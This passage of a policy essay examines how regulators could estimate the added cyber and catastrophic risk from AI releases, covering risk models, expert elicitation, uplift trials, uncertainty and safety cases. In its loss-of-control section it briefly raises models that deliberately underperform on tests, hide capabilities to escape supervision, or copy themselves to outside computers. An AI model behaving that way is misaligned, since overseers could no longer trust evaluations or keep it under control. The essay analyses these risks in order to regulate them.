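| Criminal groups capable of a large attack | 20 | 20 |
| Serious attempts per group per year | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of getting into the target's network | 50% | 52% |
| Chance of taking control once inside | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of avoiding detection until the damage is done | 20% | 20% |
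| Chance that a successful attack causes at least $10 billion in damage | 1.01% | 1.01% |

Multiplying the first column gives 0.0202 major attacks a year, and the second gives 0.0210. The formula 1 − e^(−f) turns these frequencies into yearly probabilities of 2.00% and 2.08%, so the model adds 0.08 percentage points and stays within its developer's limit of 0.10.

The margin is very thin. If the chance of getting into the network were 54% instead of 52%, the yearly probability would be 2.16% and the model would fail. The cutoff is about 52.5%, and few experts would claim to know such a figure to within half a percentage point.

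Small improvements also multiply, so together they can exceed the limit even if no single one looks alarming. Suppose the model helped criminals make 10% more attempts and raised their chance of success at each of the three steps by a twentieth (from 20% to 21%, for example). The yearly probability would rise to 2.54%, an increase more than five times the limit. A developer who compared each ability with its own capability threshold could easily miss this.

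Murray and colleagues measure added risk from a baseline without language models, whereas the draft rule's baseline includes the models of December 2026. A developer could estimate the increase over the rule's baseline by looking up the risk for the best test results available on that date and subtracting it from the risk for the new model's results. However, if both models solve every task in the benchmark, the difference is zero, even if the new model is far more capable. Murray and colleagues therefore use only benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum, and a regulator would have to keep replacing benchmarks as models improve.

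### A check with falsified estimates

Murray and colleagues also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad estimates. They took a ransomware scenario with twelve probabilities, falsified three of them, and rewrote the supporting reasons to match. They told the reviewer that some values might be false, but not which ones.

| Step | Original estimate | Falsified estimate | Reviewer's response |
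|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code on the victim's computers | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the victim's data | 90% | 25% | This step would not be a significant obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three, each time favouring a value closer to the original. This is encouraging, but it was only one person, who was looking for errors of 20 to 65 percentage points. The result is not evidence that a reviewer could tell 52% from 54%. Reviewers who see a finished estimate may also adjust their own views towards it, which would hide smaller errors.

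### Nine cyber scenarios

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to sabotage of power grids and espionage by states. They modeled each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which each quantity's probability depends on the quantities that lead to it. For instance, the chance of completing a step depends on whether the previous step succeeded and on the AI model's benchmark score.

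If an attack needs every step to succeed, the network multiplies the steps' probabilities. If any one of several independent methods can complete a step, the network uses the probability that at least one works.

The researchers used two benchmarks, one of hacking puzzles and the other of real software flaws. Neither fits every part of an attack. For example, they estimated the chance that a victim pays a ransom from the score on hacking puzzles, which involve no negotiation. Converting a real model's results into a risk estimate is also awkward, because models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. One model had solved five of the 47 software tasks, those ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. The researchers treated it as a model that could solve the 14 easiest.

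Finding people to make the estimates was harder still. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine covered a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, and each had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five fictional experts, and one human expert looked through its answers for implausible values.

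The simulated experts also made estimates for the ransomware scenario. The table shows the most likely values, with 5th to 95th percentile ranges in parentheses.

| Part of the scenario | Without AI | With AI of autumn 2025 | With AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
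| Chance of spreading through the victim's network | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
| Victim's recovery cost | $0.65 million (0.3–1.5) | $0.70 million (0.3–1.8) | $0.76 million (0.4–1.5) |

Without AI, multiplying the best guesses gives

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

With the AI of autumn 2025, the most likely total was $103 million. The $1 million difference from the total without AI doesn't measure what AI added, because the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution, while the total without AI is a product of best guesses. The two totals with AI are comparable, and the most likely loss roughly doubles, to $196 million, when AI can solve the hardest tasks.

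The ranges are wide. The total for autumn 2025 runs from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a factor of about 200. The total for the more capable AI runs from $30 million to $2.9 billion, so the two ranges mostly overlap.

Human and simulated experts also disagreed. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans expected a much larger rise in the total, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The humans made mistakes too. One apparently overlooked the baseline and estimated a third as many attackers with AI as without it.

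In seven of the nine scenarios, the average expected loss was higher with the AI of autumn 2025 than without AI. In the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, it was lower. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable AI tools might slow skilled attackers down, which is plausible. But part of the fall came from the way the simulation handles ranges. For quantities with no natural upper limit, it calculates the average as

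(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the number of attacker groups without AI is most likely 10 but could be anything from 2 to 96, with an average of 23. A simulated expert then estimates that the most likely number with AI is 12, in a narrower range of 6 to 24, with an average of 13. The estimated risk falls by almost half even though the expert's most likely number of attackers is higher. A developer could therefore understate the risk, deliberately or not, by expressing more certainty about the world with its model than about the world without it.

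Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as identifying which attack step benefits most from AI and where defenders should therefore spend their money.

### Language models as estimators

Simulated experts are appealing because human experts are scarce. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the relevant kind of crime. A regulator that judges dozens of releases a year could not rely on human experts alone.

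*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, raises the objection that the method is circular because it uses a language model to estimate the danger of language models. As models become better at recognizing evaluations, their answers may become less trustworthy. Policymakers may also give a model's answers less weight than a human expert's, even when both are equally accurate.

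Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts gave consistent estimates, which differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points between two benchmarks of similar skills. But the estimates could still be inaccurate, because five personas played by one language model can all make the same mistake. For a limit on added risk, a reasonable compromise would be to have simulated experts make the first estimates and people estimate the few steps that most affect the result. At a minimum, a developer should not use a model to estimate its own risk.

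### From expected losses to a $10 billion attack

The draft rule limits the probability of a $10 billion attack, but the nine cyber risk models estimate expected losses. Converting one into the other requires knowing how quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose 100 attacks a year cause at least $1 million in damage each. If each tenfold increase in damage makes attacks 10 times as rare, attacks causing at least $10 billion happen about once in 100 years. If it makes them 100 times as rare, they happen about once in a million years. The number of attacks and both rates of decline are invented. It would be hard to tell from data on ordinary attacks which rate is right for the largest ones, because so few attacks cause anywhere near $10 billion in damage.

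Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges describe uncertainty about average losses, and that extreme events are hard for experts to estimate and should be modeled separately. In the simplified risk model above, most of the difficulty lies in estimating the 1.01% chance that losses from a successful attack reach $10 billion. A regulator could estimate that chance once for all developers, but each developer would still have to show whether its model makes attacks larger as well as more frequent.

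### Asking for the probability directly

Another method is to ask people to estimate the total risk instead of its parts. In a 2025 study of AI and epidemics, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity specialists and experienced forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, the same risk if AI reached a stated level of ability, and the effect of safeguards. Subtracting the first estimate from the second gives the kind of quantity that a limit on added risk applies to.

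Luca Righetti (2025) also estimated an increase in probability, but started from a possible experimental result. According to Murray and colleagues, Righetti estimated how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who could make a dangerous virus.

People who estimate a total can allow for routes to harm that nobody has listed, whereas a risk model covers only the routes its builders thought of. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of splitting a scenario too finely. Experts may also picture different versions of the same step, and their combined estimate then describes no attack that any of them had in mind.

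However, a direct estimate is much harder to examine. If one forecaster expects an increase of 0.10 points and another expects 1.00, a regulator cannot tell whether they disagree about the AI model, the number of terrorists or the strength of public health systems. The wording of the question can also distort the estimate. A forecaster asked to imagine a world where AI has reached a certain ability may also imagine other changes, such as better vaccines or wider access to laboratories, but the limit concerns only what the release of one model would change.

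It makes sense to collect both kinds of estimate and look into any large gap between them. If the direct estimate is much higher, forecasters may be thinking of a route that the risk model omits.

### Uplift trials

Researchers can measure some of the inputs with uplift trials, in which they randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without an AI model and compare how often each group succeeds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends such trials as a partial check on risk models. For example, a trial could measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers complete a challenge.

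A trial detects large effects much more reliably than effects near the limit. Suppose half the participants succeed without the model. Researchers would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% at the usual standard of statistical significance. They would need about 9,800 in each group to detect a rise to 52%, the figure in the simplified risk model.

An increase to 70% at that step would raise the yearly probability of a major attack to 2.79%, far over the limit. A trial of ordinary size could therefore show that a model clearly exceeds the limit, but could hardly show that a model falls just under it.

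Trials have other drawbacks. Volunteers in a laboratory are not criminals, and nobody can run a realistic trial of a state's best hackers. Each trial also covers one AI model and takes a long time, so its results may be out of date when they appear. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks for these reasons, but they also hope to publish predictions before future trials so that others can check how accurate the predictions were. This would be a much better test of the method than agreement among experts.

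### Bands instead of single figures

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapted the nuclear industry's method differently. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, they systematically examine an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to, and the areas of life it could affect, rather than starting with a few representative attacks. They trace paths forwards from these to possible harms and backwards from the harms, and they look for harm from the system's incompetence as well as its skill. This approach is less likely to overlook a danger, but Murray and colleagues warn that it may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

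Wisakanto and colleagues place each risk in broad bands of probability and severity. These bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they can be too broad for applying a limit on added risk. If one band ran from 1% to 10%, an increase from 2.00% to 2.08% would stay within it, and the model would appear to add no risk.

A regulator could avoid this by applying the bands to the increase. An increase between 0.01 and 0.10 percentage points would pass, and one between 0.10 and 1.00 would fail. Assessors would then only have to judge which tenfold range the increase falls in, which is more realistic. An increase near 0.10 would still be hard to place.

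### Missing scenarios, linked steps and attackers who adapt

A set of risk models covers only the scenarios it includes, so the workshop participants thought many current methods give a lower bound on risk, which can be good enough for choosing between safeguards but not for showing that a model is safe.

Suppose the scenarios a developer has studied account for half of the 2.00% baseline, and its model raises that half from 1.00% to 1.08%. If the model raises the other half by as much, the total increase is 0.16 points, which exceeds the limit. Scaling up is better than ignoring the unstudied scenarios, but it misses attacks that only AI makes possible, because they contribute nothing to the baseline. Murray and colleagues accept that their selection favors familiar attacks, and argue that new kinds will be a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That assumption is less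 likely to hold the faster AI improves.

Treating linked steps as independent causes a different error. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of two steps against the half of targets with weak defenses, and a 10% chance against the half with strong defenses. The average chance for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. The true chance of completing both steps is the average of 81% and 1%, which is 41%. It is higher because an attacker who completes the first step has probably found a weak target and is likely to complete the second.

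Murray and colleagues guard against this by asking experts to estimate each step on the assumption that the previous ones succeeded. In this example, the right answer for the second step would be 82%, and an expert who forgot the condition and said 50% would underestimate the risk by about 40%. The risk models also leave out some links. For example, more criminals will probably attempt attacks if attacks succeed more often, but the models don't include this effect. Adding every possible link is impractical because the number of pairs that could be related grows quickly, from ten in a risk model with five parts to 45 in one with ten.

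Attackers also adapt, as Britain's nuclear regulator pointed out about saboteurs. If banks improve their defenses, a risk model of attacks on banks will show a fall in risk, even if the same criminals have moved on to hospitals. The nine cyber risk models don't include defenders' responses to AI, because the researchers expect attackers to adopt it faster. The draft rule counts an AI model's defensive uses, so a developer would have to add those to the risk models.

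Krystal Jackson and colleagues (2026) have proposed a Bayesian network that includes defenses, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. But standard Bayesian networks can't contain loops, so they can't represent a cycle in which an attack prompts a defense and the defense prompts a new attack. Simulating individual attackers and defenders might capture this cycle, but it would require many more assumptions. For now it is simpler to update the estimate whenever a much more capable model or a new type of attack appears.

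Safeguards are easier to include. The nine cyber risk models assume that attackers can use all of the AI model's capabilities, and Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the chance that they can get such access. If safeguards on an online service block three quarters of the attackers who would benefit from it, the increase in the running example would fall from 0.08 points to roughly 0.02. For an open-weight model, a developer should assume that safeguards block almost nobody.

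### Loss of control

Murray and colleagues believe their method also suits loss of control, because analysts can break a path to disaster into steps there too. So far they have tested it in cybersecurity, where they could start from real attacks. No loss-of-control catastrophe has happened, so every probability in such a risk model would rest on judgment, and experts could not check their accuracy against past cases.

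The test results might also be misleading. If a model deliberately performs badly on tests, or testers don't push it hard enough, it will seem less capable at every step. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of this error would matter more than any other input in a more complete risk model. It is a particular problem for loss of control, because a model inclined to escape supervision may also hide what it can do.

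Building the risk model can still be useful. It might show that several paths to disaster depend on the AI system copying itself to outside computers, so a developer would know to guard against that even without knowing the probability. But a regulator who limited the chance of loss of control to, say, one in a million per year would have no way to tell a sound estimate from a guess.

### The estimate in the draft rule

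For cyberattacks, the draft rule can at least specify who makes the estimates. Some workshop participants thought developers should produce the basic risk models and outside evaluators should challenge them. They also warned that an organization should not audit a risk model it helped build.

If every developer chose its own baseline, however, the results would not be comparable. The regulator should therefore publish the scenarios and the baseline estimates, and each developer should estimate only what its own models change:

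> The developer will estimate the increase using the regulator's baseline and scenarios, plus any other scenarios its models make possible. The regulator will appoint an evaluator who did not help prepare the estimate to check it. The release may go ahead if [ ].

The regulator could also ask two teams to build risk models separately, much as weather forecasters combine several simulations. The teams may agree that one safeguard reduces risk more than another, yet differ tenfold in their estimates of the total risk. A developer could then choose between the safeguards but would not know whether its AI models add 0.08 points or 0.80 points to the risk.

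## Deciding whether an uncertain estimate meets the limit

The single figure of 0.08 percentage points doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the hypothetical model adds more than 0.05 points to the yearly probability of a major cyberattack, and a 5% chance that it adds more than 0.25. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.08. This range, like the earlier figures, is invented. The developer's share of the limit is 0.10, and the draft rule doesn't yet specify which of these figures must be below it.

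| Figure | Meaning | Value | At a limit of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | The increase is equally likely to be higher or lower | 0.05 | Passes |
| Mean | The average, weighted by probability | 0.08 | Passes |
| 95th percentile | The increase has a 5% chance of being higher | 0.25 | Fails |

The range is lopsided because the increase can be at most 0.05 points below the median but 0.20 points or more above it. This shape, called a lognormal distribution, is common when an estimate comes from multiplying several uncertain quantities. With this range, there is about a 24% chance that the true increase exceeds the model's limit.

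### What each figure rewards

If the aim is to limit the number of attacks over many decisions, the mean is the right figure. As a simpler example, suppose a model is equally likely to add 0.02 or 0.14 points. If regulators approved 10,000 such models, the safer half would cause about one extra attack a year and the riskier half about seven. The total of eight is the same as if every model had added the mean, 0.08 points. Means can also be added across developers. If five developers each have a mean of 0.08 points, the mean of their total is 0.40, which is within the shared limit of 0.50.

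A rule based on the 95th percentile suits a regulator who wants to be confident about each decision. It gives developers a reason to do research, since the model would pass with the same mean if better evidence narrowed the range to between 0.07 and 0.09. However, a developer could also pass by overstating its certainty.

The 95th percentile isn't always a stricter test than the mean. Suppose a model has a 96% chance of adding nothing and a 4% chance of adding 5 points. Its 95th percentile is zero, so it passes, but its mean is 0.20, twice the limit. The median is even less sensitive to bad outcomes, because it doesn't depend on how bad the worse half of the possibilities is.

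The NRC compares mean estimates with the acceptance guidelines in Regulatory Guide 1.174, while the FDA applied its limits for diabetes drugs to the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

### The burden of proof and the safety margin

Requiring the 95th percentile to be below the limit puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the range in the example were rescaled without changing shape, the model would pass once its mean was below about 0.03 points. If the regulator instead had to be 95% sure that a model exceeded the limit before blocking it, the model could have a mean of up to 0.79 points, more than the 0.50 that all developers are supposed to share. The permitted mean is 24 times higher when the burden of proof is on the regulator.

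The federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would put the burden of proof on the government, which could block a model only if the threat was imminent. The 1986 *Challenger* disaster is the usual warning about this arrangement. The night before the launch, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets warned that cold weather might make their seals fail. Boisjoly later testified that the engineers had been expected to prove the launch unsafe. They couldn't, so the launch went ahead, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people on board.

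*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this case with warnings about AI. Like AI researchers, the engineers had no large statistical trials from which to derive objective probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that people who must make a choice often have only rough expert judgments, and that doing nothing is one of the options. This is a good reason not to demand proof of danger, although it doesn't justify blocking every model that somebody considers dangerous.

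A safety margin is a gap that a regulator requires between the estimated risk and the limit to allow for error. If the regulator required the mean to be below half the limit, the model in the example would fail because its mean is not below 0.05. Using the 95th percentile also creates a margin, but its size depends on how uncertain the developer claims to be. Developers can't shrink a fixed margin by overstating their confidence, but they also gain nothing from better evidence that narrows the range without changing the mean.

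Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin when the harm is more serious or harder to reverse. With a margin, regulators will block some models that were safe enough. This is easier to justify for open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

### What a clean test result shows

A developer could try to narrow the range by testing its safeguards. Suppose it makes *n* independent attempts to misuse the model, and the safeguards stop all of them. If each attempt really has a probability *p* of getting through, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

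(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a death can be 95% confident only that the risk is below 3%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies use the same rule for side effects that didn't occur in a trial, although it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

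To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a developer needs 3,000 tests with no failures. If the safeguard fails once, the developer needs about 4,700 tests in total. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion attempts requires 3 billion tests with no failures, which would take 95 years at one test per second.

The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but criminals don't choose their requests at random. If all 3,000 attempts are variations on one trick, they provide little evidence about other tricks. A criminal who finds a trick that works can also repeat it or sell it.

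Multiplying several upper bounds makes the result too pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose a request must get past two filters that fail independently, and each has stopped 300 out of 300 test requests. The 95% upper bound on each filter's failure rate is 1%, so their product is one in 10,000. If the developer knew nothing about the filters beforehand, the chance that the true combined rate is higher than this is below 1%, not the 5% that a 95% bound allows. With six steps, the result would be far more pessimistic.

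*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative", which means using all the available information and carrying the whole range of possible values through the calculation. Analysts can still add a safety margin, but only once, at the end, where everyone can see its size.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour prompted the best-known work on this problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long engineers would have to test a flight-control program that should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. On average, they would wait over 1.1 million years to see a single failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Even then,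 one failure is too few to measure the rate with any precision.

Butler and Finelli considered two shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

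The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the answer most of them give. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli showed that a century of testing could easily miss this dependence. Three versions might appear to fail together three times in 10 billion hours when the true rate was once in 10 million hours.

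Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, which examined testing, backup systems and good engineering practice. Combining these kinds of evidence supported stronger claims, but the claims often still fell short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude. A government could then leave the system unused, accept it with limited confidence, or relax the requirement, which they regarded as a political decision about acceptable risk.

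AI developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run many copies of a model quickly and cheaply. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that although faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, doubts about the test itself, such as whether it recognized every failure, then mattered more. A developer might generate 3 billion answers to dangerous requests, but it would need another AI system to judge them. If that system missed one harmful answer in 1,000, finding no harmful answers would be poor evidence for a failure rate of one in a billion.

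Littlewood and Strigini argue that the achievable figure depends on the system and the evidence. They therefore reject the view, which some people have based on this work, that any software claim beyond about one in 10,000 is hopeless. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least some useful cases, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard.

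The draft rule's limit of 0.10 percentage points is one in a thousand a year, so meeting it doesn't require extreme reliability. But tests can support only individual steps of the risk model, and connecting those steps requires judgment.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A calculated probability is correct only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the real probability of a catastrophe as

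P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound. P(X | A) is the probability in the safety report. The second half of the formula covers the possibility that the report is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The probability is then

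0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, which is 1,000 times the report's figure. Making the report's own estimate even smaller would hardly change the result.

A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite research that put the share of biomedical papers that journals would retract, if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones, at between one in 1,000 and one in 100. They divide the possible flaws into three kinds:

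- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it.
- **Model:** the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb had a yield of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.
- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

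One safety analysis of the American particle collider that Adrian Kent wrote about put the risk of a planet-destroying accident below 2 in a billion a year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk. The collider had been open for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected bound was lower than the original, so the flaw had not hidden a danger, though nobody knew that during the years the collider ran before the correction.

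Physicists have suggested much smaller probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that Europe's Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Such a figure gives the probability of disaster if the underlying theory is correct, but doesn't account for the chance that the theory is wrong.

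An unknown error in an ordinary estimate could just as well mean that the risk is lower as that it is higher. An error in an estimate of one in a billion is more likely to mean that the risk is higher, because almost every other possible value is higher. Nobody can ever rule out a flaw, but Ord and colleagues argue that this doesn't prohibit everything. Dropping a pencil, for example, has no plausible way of destroying the world, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that concern about an AI disaster also differs from what philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", in which someone controls other people's decisions by threatening them with an enormous but absurdly unlikely disaster, because the probabilities people suggest for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

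For risks well above one in a million, Ord and colleagues expect the correction to be small. That holds when flaws are rare, which is doubtful for AI risk models. In the ransomware study by Murray and colleagues, one of only nine experts apparently overlooked the baseline. Suppose the evaluator's mean is 0.08 points if the risk model is sound and 0.40 points if it is flawed. With a 5% chance of a flaw, the overall mean is 0.95 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.40, or 0.096 points, which barely meets the limit. With a 10% chance, it is 0.112 points, which exceeds the limit.

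For extinction or loss of control, the risk from a flawed safety analysis far outweighs the risk the analysis calculates. If an analysis has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster is 1% if it is flawed, the total risk is at least one in 1,000. A developer could not use that analysis to show that it met a limit of one in a million, however small the calculated risk.

A second analysis can lower the floor, because if two analyses each have a 10% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. Mangano and a colleague took this approach in a 2008 paper on the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it produced would decay, that even if they were stable they would probably keep their electric charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers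 can still see. AI researchers don't yet have lines of evidence that differ this much, and Knight and Leveson's experiment illustrates that separate teams often make the same mistakes.

### Nuclear estimates and the accident record

Nuclear power is one of the few industries with enough history to check estimates of rare accidents. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* identifies the 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of probabilistic risk assessment. The study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. American power reactors had been running for roughly 500 reactor-years when a core partly melted at Three Mile Island in 1979. If the estimate was right, the chance of such an accident by then was about 2.5%. Two months before the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had withdrawn its endorsement of the study's summary, after reviewers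 found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates.

Worldwide, five large power reactors have suffered severe core damage in about 20,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is a rate of 250 per million reactor-years. The ceiling in Regulatory Guide 1.174 is 100 per million, and the estimates for many American plants are in the tens per million. Counting the partial meltdowns at some early, smaller reactors would raise the observed rate.

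Engineers can fairly object that the comparison mixes very different plants. No American regulator would have licensed Chernobyl's design, and operators everywhere made changes after Three Mile Island. American plants have since run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years without core damage. By the 3/n rule, that record is still consistent with a core-damage frequency of up to about 670 per million reactor-years. Half a century of experience has therefore neither confirmed nor refuted the low estimates for American plants.

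Fukushima also showed a weakness in counting each reactor separately. One tsunami flooded the backup power for several reactors, so three cores melted within days. An analyst who treated the reactors as independent would have considered that almost impossible.

A risk model can reveal weak points even when its estimate of the total risk is too uncertain to compare with a limit. The 1975 study drew attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes, both of which contributed to the Three Mile Island accident.

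### Manipulated estimates

A binding limit gives developers a reason to report low estimates, and a small change can be enough to meet it. In the simplified risk model, a developer who thinks criminals would have a 54% chance of getting into a network could pass by writing 52.5% instead, and no one could prove the figure was dishonest.

A developer could commission five honest estimates and submit only the lowest. If each of five independent teams has a 30% chance of mistakenly putting a dangerous model under the limit, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them does so. The regulator should therefore require developers to register every estimate before work on it begins, and to submit them all.

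Among other remedies, Koessler and colleagues suggest involving more assessors, with varied backgrounds, from outside the company. But an outside assessor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client. In an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard than auditors whom the factories chose and paid. Factories with the reformed audits also reduced their pollution. AI risk is harder to check than factory pollution, but a regulator could choose and pay evaluators in the same way.

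Another remedy is to have a different person assess each step. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps with planning, another how much it helps with acquiring the pathogen, and others how much it helps with growing, preparing and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step can't adjust an answer to get the total just under the limit. But assessors can still guess that a lower answer helps the developer, and whoever chooses the steps and combines the answers has as much influence as before. Assessors also need to know which earlier steps to assume have succeeded.

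The regulator could make its own estimate, but it knows less about the models than their developers do, and its government may want national companies to win. The draft rule already divides the work sensibly by having the regulator supply the baseline and the scenarios.

Calibration records would help most in the long run. An assessor is well calibrated if events they give a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. Nobody can check this for $10 billion attacks, but Ord and colleagues suggest testing whether a risk model correctly predicts smaller, more common disasters. An evaluator could predict how many $10 million attacks will happen next year, or the result of an uplift trial. About 18 of an evaluator's 20 most recent 90% ranges should contain the true value. If only 12 do, the regulator should widen that evaluator's ranges. These records would reveal which evaluators are habitually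 overconfident, though a good record on common attacks would still be weak evidence of skill at predicting the largest ones.

Ord and colleagues also recommend a "blue" team that tries to assess the risk objectively and a "red" team that tries to show that it is high. The teams criticize each other's work and revise their estimates several times. This would suit a regulator, because the red team has a reason to look for the omissions that benefit the developer.

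### Safety cases

An evaluator can't judge an estimate like 0.08 without knowing how the developer reached it. A safety case supplies this reasoning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and they later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

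Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. Under the draft rule, the top claim would be that the developer's models add no more than 0.10 points. The claims below it might be that the scenarios cover the main routes to an attack, that the safeguards block most criminals, and that the developer would notice if the safeguards stopped working. Each claim needs evidence, such as a test result, and an explanation of why the evidence supports it. A reviewer can then reject one step in the argument without disputing the total estimate.

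Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method behind it. They mainly object that most AI safety cases begin when a model is finished. The developer tests it, finds no unacceptable behavior and concludes that it is safe to release. In aviation, test flights are one part of an argument that starts with the design of the aircraft and continues until it is retired. The equivalent for AI would include decisions about training data, such as whether to remove material on biological weapons, and a plan for monitoring the model after release.

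Feakins and colleagues also found arguments with missing steps. In one published template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why the evidence is sufficient. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision the company has already made. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has gone further, arguing that writing safety cases harms people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

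The criticism about timing is persuasive, because a developer has far more options before training than a week before release. Greenblatt's concern is harder to dismiss, because a document meant to show that a system is safe encourages its writers to look for supporting evidence. The same incentive lowers risk estimates. Having a red team write the opposing argument would partly address this.

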